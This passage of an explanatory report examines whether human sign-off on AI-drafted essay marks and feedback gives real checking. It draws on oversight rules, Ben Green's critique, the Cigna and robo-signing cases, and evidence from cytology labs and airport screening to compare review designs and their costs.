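The rules are looser for everyday schoolwork. The Department for Education's policy paper on generative AI makes the person who produces a document and their organisation responsible for its quality and content. Instructure's written instruction to Canvas users is stricter, but the software requires only a click on Submit.

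| Rule | What the person must do | Competence required? | Power to overrule? | Evidence of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Oversee the system | Yes | Yes | System logs, kept for six months |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision, if the institution wants to avoid the article | In guidance | In guidance | None in the article |
| UK data protection law | The same, to avoid the safeguards | In guidance | In guidance | The ICO advises logging overrides |
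| Joint Council for Qualifications | Review all of the work and decide the mark | Assumed | Yes | Boards moderate samples of marks |
| Department for Education | Take responsibility for the final document | Assumed | Assumed | None |
| Canvas guide | Review and approve every output | Assumed | Yes | A record of the approval |

None of these rules specifies how long a review should take or how many items one person may approve. A school could formally comply with most of them while giving a teacher two minutes per essay.

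### Green's two objections

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty of them restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be meaningful. Ten of the documents concern a few disputed American tools for predicting crime and child neglect, so the sample is not representative. The AI Act was still a proposal at the time.

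The first objection is that people cannot do what the policies expect. Restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to satisfy with a nominal reviewer. Rules that require reviewers to use discretion are more substantial, but Green cites evidence that people use it badly. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

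Policies that require meaningful oversight usually call for reviewers to understand the system and weigh its output against everything else they know. But explanations can make people trust wrong outputs more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. The problem with explanations applies to marking because an AI's comment on an essay serves as an explanation of the mark.

Green's evidence may understate how well teachers can review AI feedback. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A judge cannot look up the answer, so it is very hard to tell a bad prediction from a good one. A teacher can check whether an essay contains a counterargument by reading it, though the Greek experiment suggests that teachers still under-correct wrong marks even when they have everything they need.

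The second objection would hold even if reviewers were fairly good. A promise of human review makes a poor tool look safe to buy, and when the tool fails, the reviewer gets the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a plainly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the chief of police all blamed the investigators, although the chief and the vendors had put the system into use and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. A university could likewise blame the lecturer who has five hours to review 150 drafts. If 15 drafts are wrong and the lecturer misses ten, all ten will carry the lecturer's signature, although someone else chose the software and set the hours.

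Green also finds a contradiction in the reasoning behind some policies. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, but upheld the sentence under appeal by reasoning that the judge would have passed the same one without the score. If the score never changes a sentence, there is no point in using it, and if it does, the judge has not reached the sentence independently. This argument is weaker for feedback, because an AI draft can save a teacher an hour of typing even if the teacher would have made the same points.

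Regulators who treat constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated also give staff a reason to disagree just to have it on record. Green responds that a tool that needs frequent correction should be improved or withdrawn. In marking, a minimum override rate would reward someone like Reviewer C in the first section, who edits often but misses every error.

### The case for requiring review anyway

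Defenders of review rules can argue first that the rules provide accountability, since a student who appeals can ask a named signer for reasons. This argument does not depend on reviewers catching most errors.

A review rule may also deter careless use. A university that has to pay for a lecturer's time on every draft saves less money by automating feedback, and it takes a legal risk if the reviews are a sham.

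Reviewers also have knowledge that the software lacks. Green cites the researcher Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice needs human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics and context. Some evidence suggests this can work in practice. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an evaluation found that staff overrode many errors made by a tool that scores the risk to children when someone reports possible neglect. The teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, who noticed the faulty essay scores also relied on knowledge that the scoring system lacked, though no sign-off rule had required the teacher to check.

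### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX that checked each test or procedure against a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay for it. When the two did not match, the claim went to a Cigna doctor to reject.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes per claim. Former employees said that the doctors signed off on rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

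Cigna disputed the account, saying that PXDX was simple sorting software for common, inexpensive tests, that it sped up payment, and that nobody was refused care because the checks took place after treatment. The figures do not show how many of the rejections were wrong, and some may have applied the company's payment rules correctly. But 1.2 seconds is too short for medical judgement, even if the rejection was correct.

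The doctors were qualified and had the authority to approve a claim, so on paper Cigna would have passed a test of competence and authority like the one in the AI Act. But the doctors lacked the time for real review and didn't need to open the file.

Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. The surviving claims included arguments that the insurance plans promised a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and that an algorithm's decision did not fulfil that promise. The judge ruled on whether the complaint was legally plausible and did not decide what Cigna's doctors had done.

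California responded with another review rule, in force since January 2025. Only a qualified clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and the clinician must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. This is stricter than simply requiring a doctor's approval, because it specifies what the reviewer must look at. But insurers still decide how many cases each doctor reviews.

### Mortgage affidavits: thousands a month

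Around 2010, American banks were repossessing homes in large numbers. In many states, a bank had to give the court an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the loan. Software and clerks prepared these documents from the bank's records, and employees signed them. This was much like signing off on a machine's draft, though no AI was involved.

Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified that he signed up to about 10,000 documents a month without checking most of what they stated. That leaves less than a minute per document, even if he spent 20 eight-hour days a month on nothing else. An executive at another lender, OneWest, testified to spending about 30 seconds on each. The press called the practice robo-signing.

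The banks maintained that the errors were mainly procedural and that the borrowers had stopped paying. Federal regulators partly supported this claim in a review published in 2011. They examined about 2,800 files and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. However, a small number of the repossessions should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was protected by bankruptcy. The files came from the servicers, which limits what the review could reveal.

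Rubber-stamping was widespread even though most of the underlying claims were probably right. A court relies on an affidavit because it cannot inspect the bank's records itself, so an affidavit from someone who never looked at the records adds no evidence. A student who sees a lecturer's name under an AI comment is in much the same position as the court.

Lawyers for homeowners could question the signers under oath, and several large lenders suspended repossessions after the answers became public. In 2012 the five biggest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion, which also covered other abuses. Its terms required signers to have reviewed the evidence personally. They also barred the servicers from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste, a cause of rubber-stamping that the original rule did not cover.

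### Poland: one profile changed in 170

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could receive. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the program calculated the profile. The clerk could then change it.

Clerks changed 0.58% of the profiles, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation's explanations included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the program was objective. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, the clerks would have corrected at most 12% of the errors.

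That limit depends on how well the program worked, which is disputed, and nobody had an independent record of the right profiles. The override rate also counts only changes made after the calculation. A clerk who thought a person needed a different profile could adjust the interview answers instead, and some reportedly did. The rate therefore understates the clerks' influence, but these hidden changes are of little use as a safeguard because supervisors can't learn from them that the program is making mistakes.

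Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the rules on what data the job centres could collect belonged in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation. The profiling ended in 2019. Clerks had the power to overrule the program, but this had not resolved the objections to it.

### What the review rules achieved

All three cases support Green's first objection, though not always for the reason Green emphasises. Most of the research in Green's article is about people who consider an algorithm's advice and judge it badly. At Cigna and the mortgage lenders, the reviewers apparently did not consider the individual case at all. Better explanations or more training would have made little difference to a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a case. The Polish clerks, who met the person concerned, fit Green's account better.

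The cases also partly support the defenders' claims. The promise of a doctor's review gave Cigna's patients grounds to sue, and the affidavit rule gave homeowners a way to challenge repossessions. Without those rules, both companies could have automated the decisions openly, and the plaintiffs would have had a weaker case. The banks also bore most of the cost of the mortgage scandal, whereas in Detroit the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

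The rules were slow to deter cursory review. The companies processed very large numbers of decisions before outsiders learned, from leaked documents or sworn testimony, how little their reviewers did. Education has few equivalent sources of evidence, because a teacher will rarely have to testify about how long they spent on a comment.

Appeals are a weak safeguard for similar reasons. Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, according to the documents ProPublica obtained. Green argues that a right to human review puts the burden of requesting it on people who have already been harmed and may not know they can ask. Texas received tens of thousands of rescoring requests largely because school districts, which have staff and money, made them on students' behalf.

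### Approval before the tool is used

Green proposes moving the main safeguard to a two-stage process before an agency adopts the tool, but does not want governments to drop human review and let algorithms decide alone.

In the first stage, the agency has to justify in writing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests. If the algorithm is reliable and the decision needs little discretion, the algorithm can decide more or less alone. If it is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide without it. For the cases in between, Green would keep decisions with people unless research shows that the algorithm improves them.

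For AlGhamdi's exam, this would probably mean letting the AI mark the multiple-choice questions, where it almost always agreed with the lecturer, and having a person mark the questions about a friend's misleading advice. If the lecturer has to sign off on every mark, they also spend time on answers that hardly need review.

If the agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it must also show that they can do the job. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the professionals who will use the tool, followed by monitoring once it is in use. No policy in the survey required such a test in advance, and Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not require one either.

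In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the agency's report. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at an open meeting before it votes.

This would put responsibility on the people who choose the software and set the workload, which answers the second objection better than any rule about reviewers. Running the tests would be expensive for a single school, but a ministry or an exam board could run them once for many schools. The second stage is less convincing, because Green offers no evidence that elected bodies spot bad tools and describes robust public participation as an open challenge. Councillors can also approve a long technical report without reading it.

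## Which review designs keep checking real, and what do they cost?

Before a university buys a marking tool, Green's tests would show whether its staff can review the output. A department that already has the tool can still change what reviewers see, how many drafts they receive and whether anyone checks their work. No study seems to have directly compared such designs on AI-written feedback, so most of the evidence comes from medical laboratories, airports and online experiments.

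### Judgement first

In this design, the reviewer reads the essay and records a mark before the software shows its own. The reviewer may then change the mark, but the system keeps both versions.

An anchor influences people less when they see it after the other information, according to a preregistered experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026). About 290 people estimated a value from background information, and saw an anchor either before or after that information. Each person's score was the distance between their estimate and the anchor, divided by the distance between the true value and the anchor. A score of 0 means they stayed at the anchor, and 1 means they moved as far from it as the true value is. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. Showing the AI's mark after the essay should therefore reduce its influence without removing it.

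Nobody in that experiment had to commit to an estimate before seeing the late anchor. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues did, and they still moved an average of 51% of the way from their own figure to the AI's, by the simplest of the study's measures. But they had given their first figures at least two weeks earlier and may have forgotten them. A lecturer who entered a mark a minute ago might stick to it more closely.

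A lecturer's first judgement would probably hold best when the lecturer feels sure of it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases from a small puzzle experiment in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each step up in confidence cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%, whether or not the first answer was right. The evidence on large disagreements is mixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice that was far from their own view, and one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it.

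Some interfaces make people deliberate without asking for a mark first. *First Impressions* (2026) describes an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved accuracy. FeedbackWriter's empty boxes are a weaker version, since they require an action but not an independent judgement. While designing the tool, Lu and colleagues tried the stricter order, in which five teaching assistants wrote their feedback as usual and only then compared it with the AI's comments. The finished tool does not require that order.

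Judgement first saves the lecturer some writing but none of the reading. At six minutes per essay, 150 essays take 15 hours before the lecturer looks at any AI comments. The design takes much less time for short answers, where the lecturer can enter a tag such as Tutoria's "partially correct" in seconds. A hurried lecturer can get around the design by entering 60 for every essay and then adopting the AI's marks, although identical first marks would be easy to spot in the log.

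### Blind scoring of a random sample

A department can also keep its normal process and have a second person mark a random sample without seeing any earlier mark, as Texas does on a large scale. Sampling the AI's drafts measures the AI's error rate, while sampling feedback that lecturers have already approved measures the quality of what students receive.

Suppose a share p of the drafts is wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen drafts are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the sample must be large enough for that chance to fall to 5%:

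n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 2%, this gives −2.996 / −0.0202, or 148.3, so the department needs to check 149 essays. If it finds no errors in them, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of drafts are wrong. The last column of the table uses the 13-minute full check from the earlier example.

| Error rate to rule out | Essays needed, with no errors found | Time for full checks |
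|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6.3 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 12.8 hours |
| 2% | 149 | 32.3 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 64.8 hours |

The formula assumes the sample is a small part of a large batch. In a single class of 150, where 2% is three essays, 95 clean essays rule out three or more errors. Checking that many still takes over 20 hours, so it makes more sense to sample a few essays from each of many classes. One error in the sample of 149 raises the upper limit from 2% to about 3%.

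The department must also decide what counts as an error. For marks, it could set a tolerance, such as five marks out of 100, and ask a third person to settle any larger difference.

A bigger problem is that the second person misses errors too. In cervical cancer screening, technicians look for abnormal cells on smear slides, most of which are normal, and American laboratories recheck some of the slides they passed. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, cite research in which such rechecks found only 30% of the missed abnormalities, and none of the more serious ones. Most laboratories that relied on rechecks reported catching well over 95% of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies found a rate of around 80%.

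If a second marker who catches only 30% of wrong drafts finds none in 149 essays, the error rate could still be as high as about 6.7%. Hiding the first reviewer's decision may help, because a marker who knows that a colleague has approved an essay expects it to be fine.

Renshaw and colleagues also measured how accurate the check itself was. At a Montreal hospital, a technician first glanced at each of 51,792 slides for 45 to 90 seconds. A different technician then examined the slide fully without knowing the first result, and a pathologist settled any slide that either had flagged. The researchers calculated how often the quick look missed slides that the full examination found abnormal, and used that rate to correct their count of abnormal slides that the full examination missed.

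The same arithmetic would work for feedback. Suppose a lecturer's full review finds 20 wrong drafts, and a colleague's independent quick look finds 10 of those 20 plus 4 that the lecturer missed. The colleague found half of the lecturer's 20, so the 4 new ones are probably about half of what the lecturer missed. The lecturer therefore missed about 8 and caught 20 out of 28, or 71%. This estimate is too high if both people tend to miss the same subtle errors.

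In Montreal, the corrected catch rates of individual technicians ranged from 64% to 100%. Renshaw and colleagues tested whether a figure that is easier to obtain, the share of slides each technician called abnormal, could be used in place of the catch rate. The correlation between the two was 0.83 when the laboratory as a whole caught 85% of abnormal slides, but −0.03 in a selected group that caught 95%. With only 11 technicians in each group, these correlations are uncertain, but they suggest that a department could use override rates to find its worst reviewers when review is poor and would learn very little from them when review is good.

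Laboratories have also had to choose between skimming everything and checking a few items properly. In *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, Arbyn and Schenck combined 14 studies of a quick second look at slides that had been passed as normal. They estimate that quickly reviewing every such slide finds 4.7 times as many missed abnormalities as fully rechecking a random 10%, although more than nine in ten of the slides flagged by the quick review are false alarms. Results with newer ways of preparing slides have been mixed. An abnormal cell can be visible at a glance, so the comparison supports skimming for errors visible in the comment itself. It provides little evidence about misreadings that the lecturer can find only by reading the essay.

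### Planted errors

Airports measure screeners' catch rates continuously. Their X-ray software projects images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. In the European Union, screeners who score below a threshold need extra training.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers about 1.2 million of these projected threats, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compares the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

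The scores were better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find. Screeners caught 79% of the real items but a larger share of the projected ones, some of which were unrealistic and easy to see. Average scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or came to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, and Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy ones once the average score approaches 90%.

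A department that plants errors in AI drafts has to restore the originals before release. If lecturers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. If they also corrected 14 real errors in the same batch, the best estimate is that there were 20 and that 6 reached students, but the interval allows for anywhere from about 2 to 17. Catching 70 of 100 planted errors would narrow the interval for the catch rate to about 60% to 79%.

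Judging individuals takes many more tests. Buser and colleagues found that screeners each needed about 100 projected threats before their scores gave a first indication of how they differed, and an average of 214 before a score was reliable enough to have consequences for them. The airport put a threat into about 3% of bags. At that rate, a lecturer with 150 drafts would see four or five planted errors. A department can use the results to estimate the catch rate of its staff as a group, but four or five errors are too few to justify disciplining a lecturer for missing one.

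Writing believable errors to plant takes the most work, but obvious ones would make reviewers look more careful than they are. A department could reuse real mistakes from earlier terms. At least two Welsh laboratories did something similar before 1999 or soon after, mixing slides they knew to be abnormal into those awaiting a quick second look, according to *Technological advances*, a history of the Welsh cervical screening programme.

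Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, which is one reason airports use them. But Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who reports a threat and is told the system did not plant it may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. A lecturer who learns to look for planted errors could likewise pay less attention to ordinary mistakes. The worst failure would be a planted error reaching a student because nobody restored the original draft.

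### Workload caps

Cervical screening also has a legal limit on volume. The current American rule, published in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work. At the limit, an eight-hour day leaves an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The laboratory must reduce the limit in proportion for shorter days and must not use it as a performance target.

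The cap comes with other checks. A supervisor sets a personal limit for each technician, based partly on the technician's performance in a review of 10% of their negative cases, and reassesses it at least every six months. Across the laboratory, a qualified person must review at least 10% of the cases that technicians call negative, including some from high-risk patients, before the results go out. The laboratory must also record the number of slides each person examined and the hours they spent. In August 2026, the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, published proposed standards with a stricter limit of 80 cervical slides a day.

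The best evidence for a workload cap comes from screening cell slides, which closely resembles approving AI drafts. A machine selects 22 areas of each slide, and the technician may pass the slide if those areas look normal. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) asked three technicians to work at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, then about 15% faster than that. Other staff rechecked every slide.

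| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Share of abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in missed slides, from 11 to 21, could be due to chance. Elsheikh and colleagues put more weight on a fall in the share of slides that the technicians called abnormal, from 10.4% to 8.3%, but their counts do not quite match the 8.3%. Adding up the three technicians' results gives 8.6%, which is still a clear fall. Another total in the paper implies 9.7%, and a fall that small could be due to chance. The fast phase always came last, so the technicians may have been tired of the study as well as rushed.

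According to the interviews, the technicians stopped looking beyond the areas the machine had selected and ignored subtle signs that would normally have prompted a full examination. Two used a timer to keep pace. They had no quota, but they set one for themselves. They sometimes could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

A professional task force concluded that the legal limit was too high for machine-assisted slides and recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides per person per day (Elsheikh, 2015). A slide counts as half if the technician looks only at the areas the machine selected, and as one and a half if a full examination follows, so 80 quick reviews and 20 full ones add up to 70. The task force also recommended full examination of at least 15% of slides, because technicians under pressure save time by skipping it. Most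 of the missed abnormalities were visible in at least one area the machine had selected, so the technicians had looked at the evidence and still passed the slides.

These studies show that high workloads harm screening, but not how much the legal cap has helped. Measuring that would require comparing similar laboratories with and without a cap.

A marking cap could be based on how long a proper check takes, which would limit the lecturer in the earlier example to 23 essays in five hours. Whoever sets the budget would then see that a class of 150 needs far more paid time. But a lecturer could still approve 23 essays in ten minutes, so a cap needs to be combined with blind samples or planted errors. A cap is also easy to evade, for example by counting a "light review" as half an essay.

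### Selective review

A department can direct review time to the drafts that most need a person, rather than spreading it evenly. The easiest way is to choose by stakes, because marks close to a pass or degree boundary are visible in the spreadsheet and nobody has to guess whether the AI was right. This can still take a lot of time. When AlGhamdi flagged exams near a boundary, three quarters of the class needed a closer look.

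Choosing what to review by the AI's uncertainty is harder, because an AI that states 90% confidence may not be right 90% of the time. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had GPT-4o judge 41,969 factual statements from Wikipedia. They then used the known answers to convert the model's raw scores into calibrated probabilities, so that about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true. A school would need a stock of reliably marked essays to do the same, and might have to repeat the calibration for a new model or assignment.

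Even a perfectly calibrated system makes confident errors. Suppose the AI assigns 95% confidence to its drafts for 120 essays and 70% to its drafts for the other 30. The uncertain group contains about nine errors and the confident group about six. If people review only the uncertain group, the six errors in the confident group reach students unchecked. If the AI systematically gives fluent but weak essays high marks, it may assign high confidence to all of those marks. A department can find such errors only by checking a random sample of the confident drafts too.

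The software that Borchers and colleagues trained on Tutoria's log of teachers' edits predicts which drafts get edited, but it does not predict errors, so it cannot show which drafts need attention for that reason. Given one edited and one unedited draft, it picks the edited one about 75% of the time (an AUC of 0.75). Most of the edits shortened the text, so it may just be picking out wordy drafts. Errors that teachers overlooked were treated as acceptable in the training data. The software was also given only the AI's comment, without the student's answer, so it could not check whether the comment fitted the answer.

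It is not very accurate at predicting edits either. When sorting drafts into "will edit" and "won't edit", it averaged 65% correct across the two groups (confidence interval 49% to 67%), compared with 50% for guessing. A department that used it to decide which drafts to review would save its teachers some editing, but they could end up skipping drafts that contain the errors they tend to miss.

### Division of labour

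The most radical design drops sign-off for some of the work. The AI handles certain cases alone and people handle the rest, so nobody approves the AI's answers as a formality.

Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the chest X-ray experiment, tested this on their factual statements. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged statements after being shown the AI's probability for each. They did worse than the AI alone when it was confident, but better when it was uncertain. When the AI's probability was exactly 50%, which is no better than a guess, people were right 62% of the time.

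In the second stage, other participants worked under several designs. The times are averages over all statements, including those that the AI handled alone.

| Design | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
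| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Putting a person in charge of every statement gave no better results than using the AI alone. Letting the AI handle the cases it was confident about and giving people the rest was more accurate than either and took less than half the time. Showing people the AI's view of those remaining cases made no detectable difference, so a department could let lecturers mark the hard essays unaided and avoid anchoring them to the AI's view.

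Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best formula for combining everyone's judgement with the AI's would be right 75.3% of the time, barely more than the simple division achieved. They did not test a system that collects everyone's judgement first, partly because people might exaggerate their answers to influence the result.

The AI's share included statements it rated only about 70% likely to be true, so many of its decisions were wrong. The design still raised the average because the participants would have got even more of those statements wrong. The right dividing line for marking could be different, because a subject teacher may know more than these online participants and GPT-4o is far from the best current model. Essays also lack the clear right answers the researchers used to find the line.

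The drawback for students is that some of their work is never read by a person. That may be acceptable for a practice exercise, but a department cannot use this design where the rules require a person to decide each mark, as they do for coursework in England's main exams.

### A scheme for 150 essays and five hours

Return to the lecturer with AI drafts for 150 essays and 300 minutes. Suppose the essays are practice work, each with comments and a provisional mark, and that students below the pass line must attend extra classes. As before, 10% of the drafts are wrong and a full check takes 13 minutes and catches 95% of errors. The lecturer could divide the time like this:

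| Step | Essays | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a random sample before opening the AI's drafts | 12 | 156 |
| Do the same for the marks closest to the pass line | 8 | 104 |
| Correct errors and answer students' requests for a check | As they arise | 40 |
| Release the rest, labelled as AI feedback that nobody has reviewed | 130 | 0 |

The lecturer checks the random sample first because it can stop the release. If at least two of the 12 drafts contain a serious error, the lecturer holds back the rest and asks for more time. This rule would stop the release about nine times in ten if 30% of all drafts had serious errors, about a third of the time if 10% did, and hardly ever if 2% did. It therefore protects against a badly broken tool, such as one with the wrong rubric, much better than against an ordinary level of error.

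For one class, twelve clean drafts show only that fewer than about 22% are wrong. The eight borderline essays cannot strengthen the estimate, because the lecturer did not choose them at random. But if 13 similar classes use the same AI and the same scheme, and all 156 randomly sampled essays are clean, the department can say that the average error rate is below 2%, though one course could still be much worse than the others.

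The department can measure the catch rate without extra reading time by planting one error in each of two drafts, out of the 20 that each lecturer will check anyway. Ten lecturers would give 20 planted errors, enough to estimate the catch rate to within a range about as wide as the 46% to 88% above. Someone still has to write the errors and remove them afterwards.

Students near the pass line get a stronger guarantee of human review, because a person reads each of the eight essays and forms a view of it before seeing the AI's mark. But a badly wrong AI mark may not look borderline, so this check would miss a failing essay that the AI placed in the middle of the class.

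Under this scheme, the lecturer would expect to correct only about two of the 15 wrong drafts, and the other 13 would go out uncorrected. A two-minute skim of every essay might catch five or six, if the errors were visible without reading the essay. After making the corrections, the lecturer would have time for only about two full checks requested by students. If even a quarter of the students with wrong feedback asked for one, the lecturer would run over five hours. The lecturer also learns about the class from 20 essays instead of 150.

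If the marks counted towards a degree and the university required a person to decide each one, this scheme would not be allowed. With only five hours of marking time, the university would have to set fewer essays, pay for more hours or stop promising that a person has reviewed every mark.
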